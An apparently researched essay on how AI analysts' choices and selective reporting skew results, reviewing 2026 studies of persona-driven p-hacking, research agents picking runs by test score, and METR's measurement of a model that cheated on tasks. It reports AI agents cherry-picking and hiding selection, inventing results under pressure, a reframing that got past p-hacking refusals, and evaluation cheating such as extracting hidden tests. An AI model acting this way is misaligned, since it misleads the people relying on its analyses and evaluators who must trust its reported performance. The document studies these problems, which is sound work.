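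Now suppose the analyst runs 40 such analyses and reports the best one. If the tutoring does nothing and the analyses are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.9⁴⁰, or 98.5 per cent. If the tutoring works, the chance is 1 − 0.2⁴⁰, or almost exactly 100 per cent. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. The governor was going to read about a significant result either way, so it should not change her mind.

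Real analyses of one dataset are correlated, so selecting among them does less damage than if they were independent. The middle row below assumes normally distributed test statistics with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair.

| What the analyst did | Significant result if tutoring works | Significant result if it does nothing | Likelihood ratio | Justified belief, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
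| Ran one analysis | 80% | 10% | 8 | 89% |
| Reported the best of 40, correlation 0.8 | 98% | 37% | 2.7 | 73% |
| Reported the best of 40, independent | 100% | 98.5% | 1.02 | 50% |

Even with that much correlation, a governor who takes the report at face value treats the evidence as three times as strong as it is.

The analyst also knows much more than it reports. Of 40 independent analyses, about 32 should be significant if the tutoring works and about 4 if it does nothing. An analyst that finds 4 has overwhelming evidence that the tutoring doesn't work, but it can still write a truthful report of just one of those 4.

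A rule against false statements does not forbid this, because the analyst accurately reports which pupils it left out, which model it fitted and what p-value it got. The governor wrongly assumes, without being told so, that she would have seen this analysis whatever its result. To cover selection, a rule would have to make the analyst disclose how many analyses it ran and how it picked one. Even that rule would not cover forking paths, where the analyst runs only one test.

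Checking where the numbers came from does not help either. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, built a program that traces numbers in AI-written papers to the experiments that produced them. They stress that it certifies a number's source, not whether the experiment was sound. A result picked from 40 could pass, because it did come from the analysis in the report.

Economists have modelled this problem as a game between a sender and a receiver. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), the sender can run extra experiments and choose which outcomes to disclose, while the receiver sees neither the hidden outcomes nor the number of experiments. The experiments are independent, as in the bottom row of the table. A receiver who suspects concealment can discount the disclosed outcomes, but this also hurts an honest sender who cannot prove that nothing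 was hidden.

*Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022) describes a good strategy for a sender who can leave data out. The sender makes a claim, possibly an exaggerated one, and backs it with a large set of data that looks as it would if the claim were true. Having more data to choose from helps the sender even if the extra data are uninformative, so senders may collect too much when data are easy to get. In this model the sender omits observations rather than analyses, but the incentive is similar, and AI analysts have made extra analyses very easy to run.

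### Where a preference could come from

The most obvious source of a preference is the user. A head teacher may ask for evidence that the tutoring worked, or mention that its funding depends on the result. Researchers have tested how such requests affect AI analysts. They have also tested the effect of beliefs by giving the analyst a persona, a short text in the prompt that assigns it an opinion or attitude.

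A preference could also come from a reward. Developers may score a system's results during training or while it works, and a striking result may score higher than a dull one. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested the scoring steps built into two automated research systems. Their experiment shows how such a step picks among finished runs, but not how training on the scores would affect a model's later analyses.

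An AI system might have a stake of its own, for example if it analysed data on whether its developer should replace it. Neither the persona experiments nor Luo and colleagues' tests gave the analyst such a stake, so they provide no evidence on whether one would affect its work.

### Opposed beliefs about the same data

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, by Jiacheng Miao, Jonathan Pritchard and James Zou of Stanford University, tests in detail how beliefs affect an AI's analysis. They chose four questions on which human researchers have disagreed.

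| Question | Data | Opposed personas |
|---|---|---|
| Does immigration affect support for the welfare state? | About 152,000 people in an international survey, 1985–2016 | Against and for immigration |
| Does coffee affect health? | Adults in a US health survey, 2013–2023 | Against and for coffee |
| Does social media affect teenagers' mental health? | About 51,000 US high-school students, 2019–2023 | Believer and sceptic |
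| Does the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affect body mass index? | 5,912 people in a study of gut bacteria | Believer and sceptic |

Twenty agents received each persona, for a total of 160. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and had the same data and instructions apart from the persona. Each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, using the earlier results to plan every round after the first. It then picked one of its 100 models as its main finding. A run took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. The researchers kept only the 137 reports in which an AI reviewer found no major error.

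No persona included an instruction to p-hack or to reach a particular answer, and each one ended with an instruction to analyse the data "rigorously". But besides giving the agent a belief, the immigration personas described it as approaching empirical analysis "from this perspective" and trusting its own judgment about which findings were credible. Every round began with a reminder to recall that perspective.

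The instructions also required the agents to search by varying the outcome, the sample, the covariates and other choices. The agents were told that different covariates can change the sign of an estimate. Each agent then had to choose one main finding and write a script that reproduced only that model. The experiment therefore shows how a belief affects an agent that is instructed to search widely and report one result, but not that an agent without those instructions would run 100 models or leave 99 of them unreported.

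On immigration, agents with the favourable persona tended to report that it increases support for welfare, while agents with the hostile persona tended to report that it reduces support. Their estimates of how support changes when a country's share of immigrants rises by one percentage point differed by an average of 0.020, or 2 percentage points. That is large for these data, since the median estimate was a fall of only 0.17 points when the researchers later pooled thousands of the agents' models.

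Among 42 human teams from the immigration study, the gap was 0.028, so the agents reproduced about 72 per cent of it. The human figure is a weak benchmark, though. The researchers classed a team as anti-immigration if it had strongly believed the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for welfare, which is an expectation rather than a political view. The human teams may also have differed in more than their beliefs, whereas the agents differed only in their personas.

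The agents disagreed much more than the human teams about statistical significance. The gap between the two personas' average z-scores was 5.7, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. A reader who looks mainly at p-values would therefore see far more conflict in the agents' reports.

The researchers then broke the link between immigration and attitudes to welfare by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey wave. They left the rest of the data alone. The opposed personas still produced a gap of 0.008, which must have come from chance patterns. But this gap was 60 per cent smaller than the one in the real data. Real patterns, such as measures of immigration that have different relationships with support for welfare, probably account for much of the difference.

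A gap also appeared when the researchers used OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.4 instead of Claude. It persisted when they required every agent to estimate the same quantity, the effect of the immigrant share on a combined welfare score. Different interpretations of the question, which had divided the agents measuring trading volume, therefore cannot explain all of the gap.

The personas also moved the results in the expected direction on the other three questions. Pro-coffee agents reported more favourable effects than anti-coffee agents, and believers reported larger effects of social media and gut bacteria than sceptics did. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), however, belief barely changed the estimates and mainly affected the agents' verdicts.

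### How the gap grew

Because the agents logged every model, the researchers could see when the two sides diverged. In the first round, opposed personas produced nearly identical average estimates on all four questions. The gap widened over the following rounds, and choosing a main finding widened it further.

The researchers attributed the growth of the gap to two stages:

- **Exploration** is the increase in the gap from round 1 to round 10, based on the average of the ten models in each round.
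- **Selection** is the further increase from the round 10 average to the models that the agents chose to report.

In a made-up example where the gap is 0.001 in round 1, 0.011 in round 10 and 0.020 in the final reports, exploration contributes 0.010 and selection 0.009. In the actual experiment, both stages contributed substantially on every question.

This method probably understates selection. An agent could pick any of its 100 models, but the calculation compares its pick only with the average of the last ten. The gap was smaller in earlier rounds, so comparing the pick with the average of all 100 would attribute more of the final gap to selection and less to exploration.

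The agents already had their beliefs when they designed the ten models in round 1, yet those beliefs made almost no difference to the average result. The beliefs began to matter once the agents had results to react to, as in Gelman and Loken's forking paths. Fixing the plan before the agent sees any results might therefore remove most of the bias, although the experiment didn't test this. The plan would have to name a single model or commit the agent to reporting all ten, because an agent that could choose among the ten afterwards could still pick the one that best supported its belief.

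The agents' notes include one such reaction. Two agents with opposed personas fitted nearly the same simple regression, which pooled all the countries, and got nearly the same small negative estimates. The anti-immigration agent recorded that the effect was consistently negative. The pro-immigration agent described the estimates as mostly non-significant and wrote that the approach "likely suffers from cross-country confounds". It planned to add country fixed effects, separate terms for each country that remove stable differences between countries and leave only changes over time.

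Each reaction is reasonable on its own. Countries with many immigrants differ from others in wealth, history and much else, and fixed effects are a standard remedy. But both analyses had the same flaw, and only the agent whose persona conflicted with the result raised it. One pair of notes cannot show how often this happened, though scrutinising only unwelcome results would produce the widening gap that the researchers observed.

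### Which choices changed the sign

To see which choices mattered, the researchers pooled the models from the two immigration personas with those from a third, neutral persona with no stated belief. The 20 agents per persona produced about 6,000 specifications, of which 4,392 remained after quality checks and AI review. Of these, 71 per cent gave a negative estimate. The researchers drew a specification curve and used logistic regression to estimate each choice's effect on the sign, adjusting for the others.

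The measure of immigration had the most influence. An analyst can use the stock of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) or the flow (based on net migration). Using a stock multiplied the odds of a positive estimate by 0.11, while a flow multiplied them by 5.3. If positive and negative estimates were otherwise equally likely, the chance of a positive one would be about 10 per cent with a stock and 84 per cent with a flow.

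Both measures are defensible. People may react differently to a long-settled minority and to a wave of recent arrivals, and the research question referred only to "immigration". The measures have different estimands, but an agent could switch between them and still claim to be answering the question.

Agents tended to favour the measure that suited their persona. The odds of using a flow were 2.2 times as high for pro-immigration agents as for anti-immigration agents, with a wide confidence interval of 1.1 to 4.4. For stocks, the odds were 0.62 times as high. Across all the options in the curve, the more positive an option's estimates were on average, the more the pro-immigration agents tended to favour it (rank correlation 0.72). Still, the specification curves of the two personas overlapped substantially, so a persona changed how often agents used each option without confining them to a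 separate set of analyses.

The agents could find favorable methods by trial and error, without knowing in advance which options would help them. The pro-immigration agent that objected to pooling the countries planned to add fixed effects instead. Yet across the 4,392 specifications, pooling made a positive estimate more likely (odds ratio 1.4) and country fixed effects made one less likely (0.75), so the agent's plan was, on average, worse for its side. With nine rounds left, it could keep trying other combinations until some gave better results for its side.

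The researchers also trained a statistical model to predict the sign of an estimate from the choices behind it. Given a random pair of specifications, one with a positive estimate and one with a negative estimate, the model would assign a higher probability of being positive to the correct one 92 per cent of the time. Recorded choices explained far less in the human immigration study, but this model could use many more combinations of choices and had to predict only the sign of each estimate, not its size.

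The 92 per cent may also be too high. Agents often refit close variants of the same model, and the researchers did not keep all of an agent's specifications together when they split the data for testing. The statistical model could therefore have trained on near-copies of the specifications it had to predict. Even so, an analyst that knew these patterns could get the sign it wanted in very few attempts, and a count of the models it had run would then raise no suspicion.

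### Research systems that pick favourable runs unasked

Luo and colleagues tested two systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, without giving them a belief. Both are open-source programs that use language models to plan machine-learning experiments, run them and write a paper. Researchers normally train a model on one part of the data, compare versions of it on a second part (the validation set), and measure the chosen version once on a third (the test set). If they also use the test set to choose a version, its test score will tend to be too high, for the same reason that the best result from 40 analyses does.

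Each system has an automatic scoring step that compares finished experiments and decides which one to develop or report. This step has access to the test results. To find out whether it used them, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five finished experiments each. Within each project, the experiments ranked in the same order on the training, validation and test results. The researchers then made a second version of each project with the test results reversed, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. They ran the scoring step ten times on each version. If it had ignored the test results, its choices would have stayed about the same.

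| Rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the experiment with the worst training and validation results about half the time, because that experiment now had the best test result. Agent Laboratory was less affected and still chose the top-ranked experiment more often than any other. The preference came from a scoring step that had access to the test results and rewarded good ones. The users had not asked for a flattering result in either case.

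The harm depends on the size of the test set. Luo and colleagues used 10,000 test cases, so the measured accuracy of a method that is right 70 per cent of the time has a standard error of about 0.46 percentage points. If five equally good methods had independent errors, the highest-scoring one would look about half a point more accurate than it was. With only 100 test cases, it would look about 5 points more accurate.

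The systems did not take every opportunity to make their results look good. In another test, they could use two equally valid measures of accuracy, and the researchers had planted errors in the test data that lowered one measure more than the other. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it had the worse score. When the instructions listed the other measure first, Agent Laboratory usually reported both, but in three of the ten runs where the first-listed measure had the worse score, it reported only the better measure. The order of the measures seems to have mattered more than their scores. Luo and colleagues also found no sign that either system had trained on the test data.

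They did find that both systems sometimes replaced the data they were given with a subset or with a dataset of their own, and that the systems' papers did not always disclose this. In four runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported accuracies between 97 and 100 per cent, although planted errors should have limited them to about 70 or 80 per cent.

The selection would be hard to notice from the finished papers alone. When Luo and colleagues gave an AI auditor only the papers, it flagged 32 per cent of those whose results had been selected by test score and 25 per cent of the others. When the auditor also had the logs and code, it flagged 67 per cent and 27 per cent, respectively.

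These two systems used models that are now old, but newer agents have also picked favourable runs. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe InnovationEval, a 2026 test of AI research agents by the research institute Epoch AI. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Little of the claimed improvement remained after the evaluators removed the selection that the task's rules didn't allow. As in the best-of-40 example, the runs were real, but what the agents left out made the results misleading.

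Agents can also misjudge results while they are still exploring. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analyses logs from eight attempts to train a small language model faster. Of the results the agents took to be improvements, only 16 per cent beat the attempt's previous best. The agents built on 91 per cent of these supposed improvements in later experiments, compared with 20 per cent of the results they judged to be no improvement. On a set of chip-design tasks, 29 per cent of the supposed improvements were real, but the agents built on supposed improvements slightly less often than on results they judged to be no improvement (52 per cent against 60). Overly favourable readings therefore steered later work in the model-training task but apparently not in the chip-design tasks.

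There is also evidence of agents doing the opposite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents produced two research papers, and 7 of 11 people surveyed expected p-hacking or cherry-picking. The researchers read the agents' code and the raw output of the language models and found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents had started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results. In five cases, a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, but the agent in charge, which had been told to double-check the work, caught it each time. Two papers are too few to show how agents usually behave. The results may differ from InnovationEval's partly because of the task. An agent that submits its best score benefits from a lucky run, while an agent that writes a paper can complete its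 assignment with a negative result.

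## What AI analysts do when asked for support

A head teacher who wants to hear that the evening tutoring worked can tell an AI analyst that she believes it did, or ask the analyst to find evidence that it did. Experiments in 2026 tested both kinds of prompt. Asking for support could change the conclusions much more than stating a belief did, but the effect varied with the agent, the wording and the data.

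### Belief and pressure on three datasets

Martin Bertran, Riccardo Fogliato and Steven Wu ran the largest of these experiments, with 4,946 runs, in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. Each run tested one of three hypotheses:

- Soccer referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin. The data came from the original red-card study.
- Programmers take longer over a task when they can use AI tools. The data came from a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.
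- People who watch more television news hold policy positions that match their stated ideology more closely. The data came from American election surveys going back to 1948.

The researchers fixed the estimand for each hypothesis and left the other choices to the agents, which ran on two Claude models and two Qwen3 models. Each agent received one of five personas. One was neutral, one doubted the hypothesis, and one was convinced of it and had a publication that depended on the result. The two confirmation-seeking personas included instructions to search for analyses that supported the hypothesis, and the stronger version added pressure and an instruction to keep this aim out of the report.

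AI analysts with the strongly confirmation-seeking persona declared the hypothesis supported most often, and those with the sceptical persona least often. The gap in the share of runs was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 points for the programming trial. Expectations alone had only a modest effect. In all three datasets, the sceptical and positive personas produced nearly the same spread of p-values as the neutral one. The confirmation-seeking personas produced clearly lower p-values for soccer and programming, but not for television news.

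Bertran, Fogliato and Wu see a parallel with the human many-analysts studies, in which analysts' prior beliefs had little connection with their results. Borjas and Breznau's reanalysis of the immigration study weakens that parallel.

In pilot runs, some agents invented results, and others recalled the published soccer findings instead of analysing the data. The researchers therefore had another AI, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, audit the full record of every run, including the code and its output. It passed 67 per cent of the runs. The table shows the percentage it rejected.

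| Model | Sceptical | Neutral | Positive | Confirmation-seeking | Strongly confirmation-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21 | 29 | 21 | 39 | 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 41 | 48 |
| Qwen3 235B | 13 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 57 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 31 | 29 | 31 | 82 | 84 |
| All models | 21 | 23 | 22 | 53 | 57 |

Rejection rates were similar for the first three personas but more than doubled when the prompt asked for confirmation. Searching through specifications and overstating the findings were much more common in the rejected runs. The auditor was the same model as one of the analysts, so it may have been biased towards that model's style, but this would not explain why Sonnet's own rejection rate rose from 5 to 48 per cent.

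Dropping the rejected runs narrowed the differences between personas but did not remove them. The researchers do not say whether the gaps of 34 and 66 points cover all runs or only those that passed, so the gaps among passing runs may be smaller.

The audit would also do little to stop a user who can rerun the analysis. Since 43 per cent of strongly confirmation-seeking runs passed, a user would need 2.3 runs on average to get one that passed. Even with Qwen3 Coder, it would take about six. Not every passing run supports the hypothesis, so the user might need a few more, but each run took at most an hour.

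### Refusals depend on the framing

In *Do Claude Code and Codex p-hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) gave the two coding agents data from four published political science studies that had found no effect or almost none. They varied how the prompt framed the research and how hard it pushed for a significant result. The experiment had 640 runs, an average of ten for each combination of agent, study and prompt.

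Balani and Panda (2026) report in *Reporting Under Pressure* that both agents gave stable estimates under ordinary prompts. When a prompt asked directly for significant results, the agents refused and called the request scientific misconduct. But a different framing got past this refusal, and the agents then searched systematically through specifications and reported inflated estimates.

Refusal rules that prevent p-hacking are hard to design because trying many specifications can be legitimate. A researcher doing a multiverse analysis may run exactly the same specifications as a p-hacker, and an agent cannot tell from the request which results the user will later leave out. Refusing every request to try alternative analyses would also block robustness checks.

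The inflation was greater where the research design allowed more analytic flexibility. A test by Bertran and colleagues is consistent with this. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The AI analysts' estimates clustered around the team's estimate, so the choices the team had left undocumented made little difference.

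Yet persona had its largest effect in their main experiment on the programming data, which came from a randomised trial. They suggest that the gaps between personas differed across datasets because the underlying effects differed in strength. If the trial's evidence was close to the significance threshold, small differences in the analysis could have reversed many verdicts without changing the estimates much. Randomisation limits how much an analyst can change an estimate, but it does less to prevent them from changing a yes-or-no conclusion.

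Pressure can also lead agents to invent results, not just choose among defensible analyses. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), agents tried to reproduce published results from the original materials. Under neutral instructions, two agents correctly reported that they could not complete an analysis. When the prompt nudged them towards confirming the paper, both made up plausible results and filled the gaps with numbers from the paper.

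An agent's refusal in one setting is a poor guide to what it will do elsewhere. In the simulations and applications in *Inference after coding agents* (2026), frontier agents refused to select results in one setting and p-hacked up to 100 per cent of their analyses in another.

### Similar coefficients, opposite verdicts

Meysam Alizadeh and colleagues tested the effects of a belief and a request separately in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. They gave the data from the immigration study with human analysts to Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.7, and to Codex, running on GPT-5.5. The hypothesis was again that immigration reduces support for social policies. Each agent had to write a plan before any analysis, carry it out as written, and conclude whether the results supported the hypothesis, did not support it, or could not test it.

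Each agent completed 20 runs under each of three prompts. The default prompt was neutral. The second began by assigning the agent a belief that immigration strongly reduces this support and a preference for tougher immigration laws. The third, which the researchers call confirmatory, instructed the agent to try alternative defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

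Under the default prompt, Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates (about 53 per run) and Codex produced 359 (about 18 per run). Twenty human teams, drawn at random from the original study, had produced 342. Claude Code's extra analyses didn't yield more support for the hypothesis. The confidence interval included zero for 77 per cent of Claude Code's estimates, 61 per cent of Codex's and 59 per cent of the human teams'.

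The persona's belief changed some of the agents' methods but barely changed their average estimates. For both agents, the average effect went from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from what the persona believed. Human teams with anti-immigration views had averaged −0.013, compared with −0.001 for teams with neutral views.

The belief did not clearly change the verdicts either. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs without the belief and 5 of 20 with it, while Codex supported it in 3 of 20 without and 4 of 20 with. Even the larger difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). With only 20 runs per condition, though, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

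The confirmatory prompt had a much larger effect, but only on one agent's verdicts.

| | Claude Code, default | Claude Code, confirmatory | Codex, default | Codex, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates that were negative and significant | 18.7% | 26.0% | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Runs that supported the hypothesis | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The share of Claude Code's verdicts that supported the hypothesis rose from 10 to 90 per cent, while the share of its estimates that did so rose by only about seven percentage points. Someone comparing only the two sets of coefficients would have seen little sign that the prompt mattered.

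Both agents changed their methods. Claude Code used ordinary regression and clustered standard errors less often, while Codex included more years and countries. Across 193 recorded choices, the two agents' changes were almost uncorrelated (−0.06). Codex's share of significant positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 15.8 to 5.0 per cent, but its verdicts hardly changed.

### Choosing an estimate and wording a verdict

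An analyst who wants a particular conclusion can choose an estimate that favours it, or leave the estimates alone and describe them favourably. In the school's twelve-path grid, all twelve estimates were positive and four were significant. One analyst could accurately write that every estimate favoured tutoring and conclude that it worked, while another could write, just as accurately, that two-thirds of the estimates were not significant and conclude that there was no good evidence for it.

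A decision rule removes this freedom by specifying in advance which results count as support. The school could have agreed to conclude that tutoring worked only if at least seven of the twelve estimates were positive and significant. Only four were, so the verdict would have been negative, whatever the analyst hoped to find.

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's change of verdict mainly to missing decision rules. Under the default prompt, 11 of its 20 plans contained an explicit rule, compared with 8 under the confirmatory prompt. Of the 12 confirmatory runs without a rule, 10 supported the hypothesis. They found only three confirmatory runs in which the agent had actively loosened its criteria.

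But leaving the rule out of the plan cannot explain most of the change. Their totals allow one to work out what happened in the runs that did have a rule:

| Claude Code's plan | Supported, default | Supported, confirmatory |
|---|---|---|
| Contained a decision rule | 0 of 11 | 8 of 8 |
| Contained no decision rule | 2 of 9 | 10 of 12 |
| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In one place the paper says "at least 10" of the runs without a rule ended in support, so the figure for runs with a rule could be as low as 6 of 8 instead of 8 of 8, which is still most of them. If the confirmatory prompt had only made rules rarer, and runs with and without a rule had supported the hypothesis as often as before, there would have been about three supportive verdicts across all runs, given that 12 had no rule, rather than the actual 18.

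Ten of the 20 conclusions written under the default prompt quoted a rule from the plan. Only two did under the confirmatory prompt, although eight of the confirmatory plans contained a rule. Claude Code therefore seems to have dropped or ignored its rules mostly when it wrote the conclusion, after it had seen the results. The confirmatory prompt also led to less demanding kinds of rules. Six default plans required a minimum number of the separate survey outcomes to be significant, but only two confirmatory plans did.

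In one of the runs with loosened criteria, the AI analyst adopted a new rule after the analysis and counted the hypothesis as supported because 16 of 18 main estimates were in the predicted direction. As with the hurricane names, agreement on direction is weak evidence when all the estimates come from the same data.

The stable coefficients also don't rule out that Claude Code chose which estimates to emphasise. Alizadeh and colleagues measured all the estimates in each run, not only those its conclusion relied on. With 53 estimates per run and 19 per cent of them negative and significant, a typical default run already contained about ten that supported the hypothesis. The agent could obey the confirmatory prompt by emphasising those ten, without changing the distribution of all 53. What they call a problem of interpretation may therefore include selective reporting of estimates.

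Human analysts' conclusions can also diverge from their estimates. In the original immigration study, the share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions. Nobody had asked those teams for a particular answer, so some divergence occurs even without that pressure.

Balani and Panda gave a language model finished summaries of results instead of data, so it could choose how to describe the results but not how to analyze the data. The four summaries showed a real effect, an apparent effect that had another explanation, a clear absence of effect, and a study too small to tell. The model described each summary 30 times under each of four prompts, producing 480 responses. None of the prompts asked for a false statement. One was neutral, one asked for honesty, one asked for any sign of a meaningful result, and one asked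 only for criticism.

Asking for positive signs rarely produced an unjustified positive claim. A second language model, given the correct interpretation of each summary, marked only 5 of all 480 responses as making the results look better than they were. It marked all 30 responses to this prompt for the small study as wrong, but mostly because they stated too confidently that there was no effect, when the study was too small to rule one out.

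The request for criticism did more damage. In 29 of 30 responses about the real effect, the model cast unwarranted doubt on it. Asking an AI analyst to be harsh, as a guard against p-hacking, can bias its report against real effects.

These labels should be read with some caution. The judging model marked 97 per cent of the critical responses about the real effect as reaching a different conclusion, and 100 per cent as differing "only" in tone. The researchers defined the second label for responses whose conclusion is essentially correct, so the model must have misapplied at least one of the two.

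Even so, there were almost no inflated claims, whereas Claude Code gave 18 supportive verdicts. The summaries may have left less room for interpretation because they stated whether each result had survived a robustness check. Claude Code had to summarise dozens of conflicting estimates and was explicitly told to select among them. This explanation is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

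### Why belief mattered in one experiment and not in others

In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, opposed beliefs about immigration produced clearly different estimates. Alizadeh and colleagues used the same data source and found no such shift. Bertran and colleagues studied other questions and found only modest effects of belief. The experiments differed in several ways.

| | Miao and colleagues | Bertran and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
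|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs compared | For and against immigration | Hypothesis true or false | Against immigration, or none |
| When agents saw results | After each of ten rounds | Throughout | After writing a plan |
| Models fitted per run | 100 | No set number | About 53 or 18 by default |
| What the researchers compared | One chosen estimate | Verdicts and p-values | All estimates, and verdicts |
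| Effect of belief | Clear | Modest | None detected |

The best-supported explanation for the difference is when the agents saw their results. Miao and colleagues also found almost no gap in the first round, where their design was most like that of *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*. Their agents planned that round before seeing any estimates, much as the agents in the other study had to plan their whole analysis.

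However, seeing results may not be enough for a belief to influence the outcome. The agents in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* could explore the data freely and still responded little to a belief. The agents with ordinary personas did not have to search widely, whereas the ten-round experiment made every agent vary its methods and fit 100 models. The difference may be that a larger search gives a belief more chances to influence the outcome, but no experiment has tested this by varying the size of the search while holding the belief fixed.

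The choice of outcome measure must explain some of the conflict. In the ten-round experiment, the gap widened when the agents picked one estimate as their main finding, and an average over every estimate in a run cannot show that effect. But the gap had already grown before they picked one, so the choice of measure cannot explain all of the conflict.

The task may have limited the agents too. Alizadeh and colleagues required their agents to report effects for both the stock and the flow of immigrants and to include all six survey outcomes, so the agents could not keep only the measure that suited their belief. This cannot be the whole explanation either, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they made every agent estimate the same quantity.

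The studies also compared different sets of beliefs. One compared agents for and against immigration, while the other compared agents against it with agents that had no stated belief. If the two beliefs shift estimates by equal amounts in opposite directions, the gap between opposed agents will be twice the gap between either of them and a neutral agent. The ten-round experiment also reminded agents of their perspective in every round, which may have strengthened the perspective's effect.

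Newer models might be less responsive to a stated belief. The ten-round experiment used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and, in a repeat, GPT-5.4, and found a gap with both. The study that found no shift used newer or larger models from the same families, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Neither study separates the effect of the model from that of the task. Claude Code's response to the confirmatory prompt does show that a newer model can still be easy to steer in other ways.

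Researchers could learn something from the existing records before running new agents. The ten-round experiment included a neutral persona on immigration, so they could compare it with the anti-immigration persona alone. They could also identify the estimate that each conclusion in the other study emphasised and check whether the belief had changed those estimates.

A new experiment on the immigration data could then vary the suspected causes independently. It would need three beliefs (for immigration, against it and none), two search sizes (10 or 100 models), two timings (a full plan in advance, or ten rounds with results after each) and two AI models. That makes 24 combinations. With 20 runs of each, there would be 480 runs, which would cost about $800 at the ten-round experiment's price of $1.68 per run, though newer models may cost more. Each agent would learn only at the end that it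 had to name a main estimate and write a verdict. The possible explanations predict different results:

- If reacting to results is the cause, beliefs will separate the estimates in the ten-round version but not in the version with a full plan.
- If the size of the search matters, the gap will be wider with 100 models than with 10.
- If agents mainly select from what they have already run, the main estimates will differ between beliefs while the averages of all estimates stay close together.
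- If the AI model is responsible, one model will show a gap and the other will not, even with the same belief, timing and search size.

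## Analytic choices in measurements of AI systems

Claims about AI systems, such as how capable a model is or how fast its price is falling, also depend on data analysis. A company or a government may act on such a figure without seeing what other defensible analyses would have given.

### One model, three time horizons

METR tests AI models on software tasks and reports each model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is how long a person takes to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In January, METR (2026) explained that the horizon measures the human labour an AI can replace, and warned that readers often mistake it for the time the AI can work on its own.

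The suite has about 230 tasks, which take people from one second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times, and each attempt passes or fails. METR (2026) sets out the curve that it fits to the results in a March study of its modelling assumptions. For a task of length *t*, it can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50 per cent horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is 12 hours and β is 0.6. The model then completes 82 per cent of one-hour tasks, 50 per cent of 12-hour tasks and 40 per cent of 24-hour tasks. Because the curve is so shallow, small changes in the pass rate move the horizon a long way. If the model passed 60 per cent of the 12-hour tasks instead of 50, and β stayed the same, its horizon would almost double to nearly 24 hours.

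In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. In one case, code that Sol hid in its intermediate submissions revealed information about a task's secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon under three rules.

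| Attempts with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR's standard rule counts cheating as failure, so applying it to Sol keeps the figure comparable with those of earlier models. An employer who wants working software could defend the rule, because a program that only fools the tests is useless. But the rule may underestimate what Sol can do, since a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly.

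Leaving these attempts out is reasonable if Sol cheats on easy and hard tasks alike, because the attempts don't show whether it could have solved the task. If it cheats mostly when it is stuck, the rule removes failures and makes the model look better, just as dropping poor attenders from the tutored group could make the tutoring look more effective. The exclusion also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most.

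Someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might count cheating as success, because finding a flaw in a test environment takes skill and an attacker would not care about the rules. But a model that finds the answer to a 20-hour task in a badly protected file has not done 20 hours of work, so the task's length is a poor measure of how hard the cheating was.

The three rules therefore estimate different quantities. The standard rule's confidence interval excludes both of the other estimates because it covers uncertainty about the tasks and attempts but not about the choice of rule. The two higher estimates are also extrapolations, since no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. A horizon of 270 hours is at least nine times the length of the longest task.

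METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. The result depended on the choice of rule and on how well METR detected cheating, since undetected cheating counts as success under every rule. METR also thinks the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, METR judged that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models.

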